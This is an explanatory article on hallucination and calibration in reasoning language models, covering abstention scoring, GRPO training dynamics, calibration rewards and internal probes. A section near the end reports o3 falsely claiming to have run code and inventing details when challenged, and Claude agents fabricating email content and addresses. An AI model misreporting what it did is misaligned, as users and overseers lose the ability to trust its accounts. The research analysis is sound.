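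*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found even less adjustment. It tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points for wrong answers, and they almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence was better calibrated with thinking on, with an expected calibration error of 0.47 compared with 0.74. But at penalties of 10 or more, the thinking version made the choice its stated confidence implied only 12% of the time, compared with 18% for the ordinary version. Part of that drop may come from its lower stated confidence, which meant it should have abstained more often. When the researchers used each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer or abstain, every score improved, but all remained below zero.

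Wording may explain some of the difference between these results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using OpenAI's wording. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though a higher threshold should never lower it. The added line made clear that abstaining was an acceptable reply, but the value of the threshold had little effect on how often the models abstained.

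Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold. These were small models, and the frontier models on SimpleQA did respond to the threshold. But a developer who adopts OpenAI's scoring proposal can't assume that a model will follow the stated rule without training, and that training is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train one model on many thresholds, which failed to produce a consistent strategy. It also describes another group's argument that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every level of risk.

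Some tests have adopted parts of the proposal. AA-Omniscience and Anthropic's net score both subtract a point for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5. However, AA-Omniscience is the kind of specialized test that OpenAI considers insufficient. Kalai and colleagues don't regard the calibration error reported for Humanity's Last Exam as a substitute, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would score perfectly on it. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, companies competing for customers probably won't hurry to adopt scoring that exposes their products' weaknesses.

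### Does the incentive explain reasoning models?

The argument should apply more directly to the training of reasoning models than to the benchmarks OpenAI wrote about. In RLVR the score is the training signal, whereas a benchmark influences a model only through its developer's decisions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* makes this connection for GRPO training on GSM8K, where any response without the correct number earns zero.

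*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports the kind of experiment that Naboulsi called for, though on mathematics instead of citations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K problems, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong one. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the test problems and got 70.1% of its answers right, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34 points.

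| Penalty, relative to break-even | Penalty in points | Abstention after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.59 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | about 6% |
| Four times | 9.38 | 99% or more (two runs) |

The reward clearly controlled whether the model answered, but the model didn't learn to answer only when that would raise its expected score. At the highest penalty, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds 90%, yet the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the lowest penalty, the threshold is 37%, and the model kept answering almost everything, presumably including problems it had little chance of solving. A penalty can therefore replace constant guessing with constant abstention. The run with a penalty of 2.93, just above break-even, may have kept answering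 because the model became more accurate as it trained. At that penalty, answering raises the score on average once accuracy passes about 75%.

This experiment can't show that an ordinary outcome reward removes an existing tendency to abstain, because the model hardly ever abstained to begin with. The hallucination tax study is better evidence, since its models refused fewer unanswerable questions after training on answerable ones. By contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers.

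This incentive can explain factual hallucination only if the habit of guessing also carries over from one subject to another. A model trained mostly on mathematics and code could learn to attempt every equation but still decline to guess birthdays. The evidence that the habit spreads is limited and comes mainly from Tulu 3 and from the small models in the hallucination tax study, which also refused fewer unanswerable factual questions after training.

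Models also guessed before this kind of training was introduced. GPT-4o, a conventional chat model, rarely declined a SimpleQA question. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Outcome rewards can't be the original cause of such guesses, though they may preserve or increase guessing.

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't make guessing unavoidable, since o1 and gpt-5-thinking-mini often abstained. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA again, first with no scoring rule and then with an instruction never to abstain. The share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error share rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so declining those questions as a group was the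 better choice under any confidence threshold above roughly 0.1.

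## What happens to confidence during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward makes a model more likely to give the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is right. The probabilities it assigns to its own words often rise too. This doesn't always make the model more overconfident, because its accuracy usually rises as well. The confidence it states in words tends to be high both before and after training, and studies disagree on whether training makes it a better guide to which answers are right.

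### One GRPO step

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right six times. The average reward is 0.75. After subtracting this average from each reward, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. The result is the attempt's advantage:

$$\text{right: }\frac{1-0.75}{0.433}=+0.58\qquad\text{wrong: }\frac{0-0.75}{0.433}=-1.73$$

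GRPO then makes the tokens in the six right attempts more likely and those in the two wrong attempts less likely. Each wrong attempt is weighted three times as heavily, but there are three times as many right ones, so the two groups have equal total weight. Both changes shift probability towards the right answer, which the model should now give slightly more than 75% of the time. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step in an attempt that reaches the right answer also becomes more likely.

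The advantages change as the model improves:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tracked these quantities while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. By step 240, the average token probability was close to 1 in wrong solutions as well as right ones. The researchers conclude that once a model can effectively solve a problem, further training on it mostly sharpens the probabilities without improving accuracy. The model rarely learns from hard problems. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts include a right one only about 8% of the time, and otherwise it learns nothing from the problem.

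Zhou and colleagues measure how predictable a model's text is to that model. A high value for a wrong solution means the model would probably write something similar again, but not that it would state a high chance of being right.

### Why the model settles on one answer

Suppose a model can't tell a large group of questions apart. The obvious answer is right for 75% of them, and a second answer is right for the other 25%. If the model gives the obvious answer a fraction *x* of the time, its expected reward is

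$$0.75x+0.25(1-x)=0.25+0.5x$$

This is highest when *x* is 1, so the best policy is always to give the obvious answer.

| Policy | Expected reward | Agreement among samples | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the obvious answer 75% of the time | 0.625 | 75% | 75% |
| Always give the obvious answer | 0.75 | 100% | 75% |

When confidence is measured by agreement, the model appears perfectly calibrated under the first policy and overconfident by 25 points under the second, even though the second is more useful to anyone who asks a question only once.

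Pretraining favours the first policy. It penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. On average, that penalty is smallest when the model gives the obvious answer a probability of 75%.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) built a theory of calibration on this property in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time but is right only 60% of the time, making that answer less likely would lower its pretraining loss. They argue that pretraining should find such easy improvements, provided the model can predict how it is likely to answer before it starts writing. Training on rewards does not guarantee that this kind of overconfidence will be corrected.

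In more than 650 experiments, researchers asked models each question 50 times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that gave short answers were nearly always well calibrated, including on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, but chat models were often overconfident. Developers had used several kinds of post-training on the chat models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

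Pretrained models that wrote out a chain of thought were underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different answer. Reinforcement learning could improve the calibration of a model like this by making its samples agree more often.

### Calibration worsened before RLVR

Post-training was already damaging calibration before developers widely used RLVR. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, using the token probabilities of the letters A to D as its confidence. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern across three versions of one Mistral model, using agreement as the measure of confidence. The version fine-tuned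 on example responses was still fairly well calibrated, but the version trained further on people's preferences was not.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a possible cause of overconfidence in models' stated confidence. The researchers attached different confidence scores to identical responses and tested them on two reward models of the kind used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both gave higher rewards to responses with higher confidence scores, even when the response was the worse of a pair. An outcome reward doesn't have this bias. But developers often use both kinds of reward, as DeepSeek did for R1, so a finished reasoning model's overconfidence may come partly from RLHF.

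### A training run from start to finish

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence over about 120 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems, with its long reasoning mode switched off. Average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, equivalent to a drop in standard deviation from about 8 percentage points to 3, so by the end the model was almost equally confident in everything it wrote.

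The paper defines this confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a long solution, that product would be tiny. Even at a probability of 0.98 per token, 500 tokens would give 0.00004. The reported values are therefore probably averages per token, or cover only the final answer.

The researchers also asked the model to state its confidence. These are its average results on five mathematics tests:

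| Training | Kind of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Before GRPO | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Accuracy rose by about 11 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but both kinds of confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, stated confidence separated them only slightly better than chance.

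Ma and colleagues conclude that GRPO made the model more overconfident, but their evidence is weak. They rely on positive calibration error (PCE), a version of ECE that includes only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. For token probabilities, PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their definition, PCE can't exceed ECE, because it adds up only some of the same gaps, yet the trained model's PCE of 0.362 is above its ECE of 0.248. They may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident groups instead of by all answers, in which case PCE could rise while total overconfidence fell. For stated confidence, even PCE fell, from 0.426 to 0.363.

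A simpler comparison also suggests that overconfidence didn't grow. On AIME 2024, the test used to track confidence during training, average confidence rose by about 10 points and accuracy by 15. The gap therefore shrank by about 5 points, but confidence still exceeded accuracy by more than 50.

Some models have little room to become more confident. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3 models to answer multiple-choice questions and to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The probability of the token that gave the final decision was already close to 1 in most cases before training, and GRPO barely changed it. On one set of common-sense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.8%, and its ECE fell from 0.168 to 0.148, mainly because it got more answers right.

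Yaldiz and colleagues also sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models to see whether GRPO could have favoured better-calibrated ones. They concluded that no such responses were available, because the chain of thought had nearly always settled the decision before the final token. Fine-tuning the same model to answer directly, without reasoning, cut its ECE to 0.060 but improved accuracy by less than a point.

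### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Adding a calibration penalty to the reward can reduce accuracy. When Ma and colleagues added a Brier-score penalty to the reward for right answers, ECE fell to 0.139, but accuracy was 56.5%, about four points below the best result with ordinary GRPO. They argue that training for calibration conflicts with training for accuracy.

Suppose a model produces two solutions to a problem equally often, a right one with 95% confidence and a wrong one with 85%. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 90%, so it is overconfident and should become less confident. But if training raises the right solution's share to 60%, average confidence rises to 91%.

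Their proof generalizes this example. Let *R* be 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, let *φ* be the solution's confidence, and let *ℓ* be a calibration loss that depends on average confidence *c*. The alignment between the training directions that improve accuracy and calibration is

$$\langle\nabla J_{\text{acc}},\nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

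For an overconfident model, raising *c* increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. If correct solutions tend to have higher confidence than incorrect ones, the covariance is positive too. The alignment is then negative, so a step that improves accuracy makes calibration worse.

However, the proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence. In the example, accuracy rises by 10 points and average confidence by only 1, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 31. Making the wrong solution more common would lower average confidence to 89% but widen the gap to 49 points. Improving accuracy therefore often improves calibration, as the falling ECE in the table suggests.

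Accuracy more likely fell because GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response. A penalty for a badly chosen percentage therefore also makes the reasoning before it less likely, even if that reasoning was sound.

The paper also overstates its explanation for rising confidence. Its appendix shows that any mixture of correct solutions earns the same outcome reward, which contradicts its claim that, without a term to preserve variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single solution. The reward can explain why a model settles on one final answer, but not why it would always reach that answer in the same words.

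### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the answer and the confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. The usual correctness reward affects only the tokens before the marker, and a calibration reward affects only those after it.

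The calibration reward increases as the stated confidence gets closer to a target, which is the average of the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875, for a right attempt and (0 + 0.75)/2, or 0.375, for a wrong one. The group's share gives a steadier estimate of how hard the question is, while the attempt's result teaches the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

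| Version of DCPO | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Group results only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Individual results only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Without separate rewards for answer and confidence | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The full DCPO method was as accurate as ordinary GRPO and much better calibrated. Removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration error, which supports the idea that a shared advantage causes much of the damage. On three programming tests, DCPO matched GRPO's average accuracy of about 51% and had an ECE of 0.175, compared with 0.287 for GRPO. It also improved calibration in a larger Qwen model and a Llama model, though the Llama model's ECE was still above 0.3 on most of the harder tests. None of the tests measured recall of facts from memory.

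DCPO's reward has a flaw, too. The paper's proof that the best stated confidence equals the true chance of being right assumes a proper scoring rule, but the actual reward uses the absolute difference between confidence and target, which isn't one. Suppose a model gets a question right 75% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right. Its target is 0.875 three times out of four, and stating that more common value minimizes the average absolute error. The model would therefore do best to state 87.5% confidence instead of 75%.

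### When the outcome itself is uncertain

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good calibration either, because the training algorithm can distort calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event, such as the probability that suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

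One study compared GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and with two other algorithms, RLOO and PPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and PPO uses a second network to predict the reward. The study tested all four on a tiny model with artificial data, where the true probabilities were known, and on Qwen3-4B with data from real gene experiments.

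| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without dividing | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Of the four algorithms, only standard GRPO produced overconfident forecasts. On the artificial data, it trained the model to forecast 99% for every event with a true probability above 50%, and 1% for every event below 50%. Models trained with each of the four algorithms were about equally good at predicting which outcome was more likely, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

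To see what the division does, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%.

| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, without dividing | Advantage of 90%, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

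If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a 90% forecast gains a little when it happens and loses a lot when it doesn't. Without division by the standard deviation, the 90% forecast's average advantage is negative, so training favours the correct forecast of 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, and because the gain occurs more often, training favours 90%. This bias grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

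This result matters more for developers who add a calibration reward to GRPO than for those who use an ordinary outcome reward, which doesn't depend on the stated probability. Under an outcome reward, the division changes how much each question counts in training but not which answers training favours, so the result doesn't explain overconfidence in that case.

Bereket and Leskovec also tested clipping, which limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability, and found that it made no difference to calibration in their artificial-data experiment. Zhou and colleagues blame clipping for the rise in token probabilities because it limits decreases, but it also limits increases.

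### Fewer different answers

Concentration can also keep a model from giving good alternative answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on medical cases in which several diagnoses were reasonable. They rewarded one version for giving a single accepted diagnosis per response, and the other for each accepted diagnosis among the three different ones it gave. Across 30 diagnoses per case, the single-answer version produced about four different ones on average and the multi-answer version about eight. The multi-answer version also found more of the accepted diagnoses.

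Under the single-answer reward, mentioning pneumonia gains a model nothing if "tuberculosis" already earns the full reward. The multi-answer model gave more varied diagnoses, but its top diagnosis was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. Because this compares two trained models, it doesn't show how much variety the original model lost during training.

Puri and colleagues also measured stated confidence. The ECE of the top diagnosis was 0.34 for the single-answer model and 0.16 for the multi-answer model, although neither was trained with a calibration reward. Higher accuracy can't explain the improvement, because the multi-answer model was less accurate. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 84% and 58%, respectively. Naming alternatives may have made the model less confident in its top diagnosis, as Yoon and colleagues'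 experiments on chains of thought suggest. The format may also have lowered the numbers mechanically. In a related experiment, Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its percentages for the three answers add up to 100%.

### Does stated confidence change in the same way?

The confidence percentages a model states don't necessarily rise along with its token probabilities and the agreement among its answers. An outcome reward doesn't depend on the stated percentages. But if the model tends to state higher percentages in correct attempts, training can still raise the average by making those attempts more common.

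In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the model wasn't asked to state its confidence during ordinary GRPO training, so any change in confidence was a side effect. Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that average stated confidence rose from about 90% to 95%, while accuracy rose 11 points. Lee and Lee's measurements before and after training imply a similarly small rise in confidence for Qwen2.5-7B.

The two studies found opposite changes in discrimination in the same model, Qwen3-8B. On mathematics, its AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53 in Ma and colleagues' tests but rose from 0.51 to 0.66 in Lee and Lee's. Differences in training problems, prompts or the use of long reasoning could explain the opposite results.

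Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that models state only a handful of different confidence values, so right and wrong answers often get the same one. This was true before reinforcement learning and remained true after ordinary GRPO, training with a Brier-score penalty, and DCPO.

Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't fix overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B was overconfident after such training but well calibrated after training with rewards based on the Brier score.

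## What else could cause the errors?

Several other explanations have some support, but no study has shown that any of them is the main cause. False claims in the chain of thought can carry over into the answer, fine-tuning can disturb stored facts, and a model can invent an account of work it never did. Models also seem to have better information about which questions they can answer than their stated confidence reflects. In a small logic experiment, the model's internal activations still showed the right answer after reinforcement learning had taught it to bluff.

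### False claims inside the chain of thought

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, traced false claims through DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. Their questions were about RFCs, the numbered documents that define Internet standards, so they could check every answer against a text.

In one question, R1 had to name the earlier document that RFC 3866 replaced. R1 incorrectly recalled RFC 3866 as a standard for email headers, when it concerns language tags in a directory protocol. After going through several email standards, R1 made up a web search result that gave RFC 3866 the wrong title. It then treated this result as confirmation and wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

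The researchers collected 439 recall questions that R1 got wrong in at least four of five attempts. They also wrote "why" questions containing three false facts each, and kept 484 for which R1 failed to correct all three in at least four of five attempts. For comparison, they used 500 "why" questions that R1 always answered correctly.

| Average per chain of thought | Correct answers | Failed recall | False facts in the question |
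|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.73 | 7.01 |
| Times the model re-examined its reasoning | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hedging words | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |
| Repetitions of each key claim | 1.31 | 1.42 | 2.06 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection strengthens false claims, but in R1 it evidently removed many errors as well as preserving others. In the failed recall chains, the average false claim came roughly 72% of the way through, as it would if early mistakes led to later ones. But R1 corrected or rejected 54% of the false claims it generated in those chains, and it repeated key claims only slightly more often than in the correct chains.

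When the question contained false facts, R1 adopted only 26% of them. But it also produced about five false claims of its own per chain and kept 56% of those. One question asked why network nodes must validate a checksum, a simple test for transmission errors, to prevent forged authentication codes. R1 wrote that the authentication code should already prevent forgery, but kept generating false ways the checksum might matter. Lu and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's tendency to fit its reasoning to the user's question.

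The comparison with correct answers is weak because the failed recall questions asked for details such as dates and document numbers, while the correctly answered ones asked for explanations. Doubt and repeated attempts may be more common when a model has to recall a number. Questions that all contained false facts allow a closer comparison, and on these the chains in which R1 corrected every false fact were slightly longer (1,254 tokens) than those in which it failed (1,173 tokens). The study also didn't test a non-reasoning model, so it can't show that R1 would have made fewer errors without a chain of thought.

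### Correcting the first mistake rarely fixed the answer

If an early false claim causes a wrong answer, correcting the claim should often fix the answer. Lu and colleagues tested this on 40 chains that contained hallucinations. They inserted a correction before, at or after the first false claim, deleted the rest of the chain and had a model continue from there. The model accepted 71.83% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the edits removed the hallucination from the answer. Earlier corrections had more effect than later ones.

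The researchers call this resistance to correction "chain disloyalty", but missing knowledge could produce the same result. A model that learns the true subject of RFC 3866 may still not know which document the RFC replaced. The model that continued the chains was also different from the one that wrote them. It was a distilled version of R1 with 14 billion parameters, which probably knows fewer obscure facts than R1.

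The experiment also had no control in which the model restarted from the same point without an edit. The researchers annotated 150 continuations, which is the total from three edits to each of the 40 hallucinated chains and one false insertion in each of 30 correct chains. Some answers would have changed by chance, so even the 22.5% may overstate the effect of the corrections.

Tests that lengthen reasoning give mixed support to the idea that errors accumulate. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA, but mostly to questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. On invented names, its hallucination rate was lower at medium effort than at low effort, and Jung and Gonen conclude that a larger reasoning budget can't by itself explain why reasoning models hallucinate. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, a 2025 blog post, reports that o3-pro, a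 version of o3 that thinks longer, hallucinated about as often as o3 in outside tests.

A model may also keep its first answer however long it reasons. According to Hu and colleagues, one study found that reflection mostly confirms the answer a model has already reached. That would preserve early errors, but also correct answers.

### Can outcome rewards destabilize training?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, propose three ways outcome rewards could cause hallucination, apart from rewarding lucky guesses. They argue that such rewards make training updates noisy, force the model to keep its answers varied, and leave it stuck on some wrong answers. They give a theorem for each claim, but the theorems do not fully support the paper's conclusions.

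The noise argument uses a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a right answer produces an update *g* and a wrong answer produces none. If the model is right with probability *p*, the variance of the update is

$$\text{Var}=p(1-p)\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The theorem describes this variance as extremely high when *p* is small, but the formula gives the opposite. The variance is 0.25‖*g*‖² when the model is right half the time and only about 0.01‖*g*‖² when it is right 1% of the time. What does grow is the noise relative to the average update:

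$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{average}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This ratio is 1 at *p* = 0.5 and about 10 at *p* = 0.01, so learning from rare successes is erratic, as Li and Ng argue. But each update from a success still makes a right answer more likely, so the theorem explains slow learning better than it explains new false beliefs.

Their second argument is that a model must keep trying varied answers to find the rewarded ones, and that this randomness produces hallucinations. The proof assumes that every unexplored answer keeps some minimum probability, and concludes that the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, must stay above zero. It doesn't show that an outcome reward enforces this minimum.

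Experiments usually find the reverse. Hu and colleagues report that basic reinforcement learning algorithms easily cause entropy to collapse, and Ma and colleagues' model became more certain of its own words throughout training. Hu and colleagues still repeat Li and Ng's explanation when they discuss hallucination, without reconciling it with the entropy collapse they report. Li and Ng sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's randomness in place. They could have tested the role of randomness directly by repeating the test with the model always choosing its most likely next token.

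The third theorem is sound but narrow. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a problem learns nothing from that problem, just as it learns nothing from any problem it never solves. This explains why training may fail to remove a confident error, but not how the error arose. The theorem also applies only to problems used in training, so it can't directly explain why a model trained on mathematics gives a wrong birthday.

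### What Li and Ng measured

The theorems are separate from the paper's experiments, which compared released models on three tests. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese, and HaluEval tests whether a model can pick the correct one of two answers. Each cell shows the non-reasoning model's score, then the reasoning model's. Higher scores are better.

| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
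|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |

Li and Ng conclude that reinforcement learning greatly increases hallucination, but o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests. Scores fell most in distilled models, which DeepSeek trained without reinforcement learning, so none of the three proposed causes can directly explain those drops.

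The distilled models' HaluEval scores are also suspiciously low. Random guessing would score 50%, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, possibly because it often failed to give a usable reply. If its usable replies were right half the time, about 77% of its replies would have been unusable. Unusable replies would be a problem, but they aren't false statements of fact.

DeepSeek-R1's lower scores are better evidence of a real decline, although R1 did better than V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Li and Ng inspected 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 didn't, and attributed most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. They didn't measure whether noisy updates, randomness or stuck answers had produced those steps. The success of their alternative training method can't separate these causes either, because the method rewards factual reasoning directly.

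### Inventing an account of work it never did

Some false statements are about the model's own actions. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. For example, when asked for a large prime number, o3 gave a number that wasn't prime and claimed to have tested it with software. In other conversations, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When challenged, it often defended these claims by inventing more details.

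Transluce had human testers and automated agents hold the conversations, then searched the transcripts with an AI analysis tool. It also compared several OpenAI models and found that false claims of having used code were more common among the reasoning models than among the conventional GPT models. The testers were trying to provoke false statements, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

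Transluce suggested several causes. Models learn from human text, in which people truthfully describe running code on their laptops. Human raters may reward a model for saying it ran code if they can't check the claim. A model that had a code tool in training may also behave as if it still has one.

Another hypothesis, specific to reasoning models, is that some false claims arise because the model can't see its reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's system discarded the chain of thought after each reply. If a user then asked how o3 had found a number, the model no longer had a record of its reasoning, and could either admit this or make up a plausible method. This can't explain false claims in the first reply, when the chain of thought is still available. Running the same conversations with and without the earlier reasoning would test the hypothesis directly.

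Later models still make false claims during tasks. In AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four Claude models working as agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications, and the agents invented most of the addresses. Developers have since reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 makes fewer false claims about finished tasks and that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer about its abilities. None of these results comes from Transluce's test, so they don't show how much the tendency to invent code runs has changed.

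### Can training damage stored knowledge?

Fine-tuning can make a model less reliable if it teaches facts that the model didn't already know. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained only on familiar facts with models trained on data in which one type of fact was unfamiliar. Performance fell as the share of unfamiliar facts increased. The fall correlated with the model's attention to key entities, meaning how strongly its processing drew on the important names.

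This could help explain why distilled models often recall fewer facts than their backbones. A small model trained on R1's reasoning has to imitate statements about things that R1 has learned but the small model hasn't. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own attempts, so it introduces fewer unfamiliar facts. But the study didn't test distillation, and its real-world experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. A direct test would train the same small model twice, once on all the reasoning text and once with unfamiliar facts removed.

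The order of training may also matter. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which supervised fine-tuning made models worse at tasks unlike their training data, and later reinforcement learning partly reversed the decline. This would fit the better factual scores of models that had both stages, but the studies mainly tested reasoning rather than recall.

Lower accuracy after training doesn't prove that the model has lost a fact, because it may still store the fact but fail to retrieve it, as DeepSeek-V3 often did on PopQA. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* also found no simple link between how much a model's parameters changed and how much accuracy it lost.

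### Signals of correctness inside the model

A model's internal activations may also contain information about its likely errors that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers look for this information by training probes on the activations.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six reasoning models working on mathematics and logic problems. On the mathematics problems, the probes usually separated right intermediate answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs above 0.9 in the best case. They could often predict correctness before the model had finished writing the answer. Stopping the model once a probe gave an answer a high probability of being correct cut reasoning tokens by up to 24% without lowering accuracy, which suggests that the model wasn't making full use of this information.

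The researchers also compared a distilled Llama model with an ordinary chat version. The probe did much better on the distilled model, which suggests that training on long reasoning can strengthen the signal. But the distilled model's activations came after a long chain of reasoning that might include checks of the answer, while the chat model had written only a short solution. The signal may therefore come partly from the written reasoning. Probes also transferred poorly from mathematics to logic, so they may have learned patterns specific to each kind of problem.

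Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested factual recall in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a probe on the model's activations just before the final answer, using graded answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, including the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence and of the probe.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
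|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
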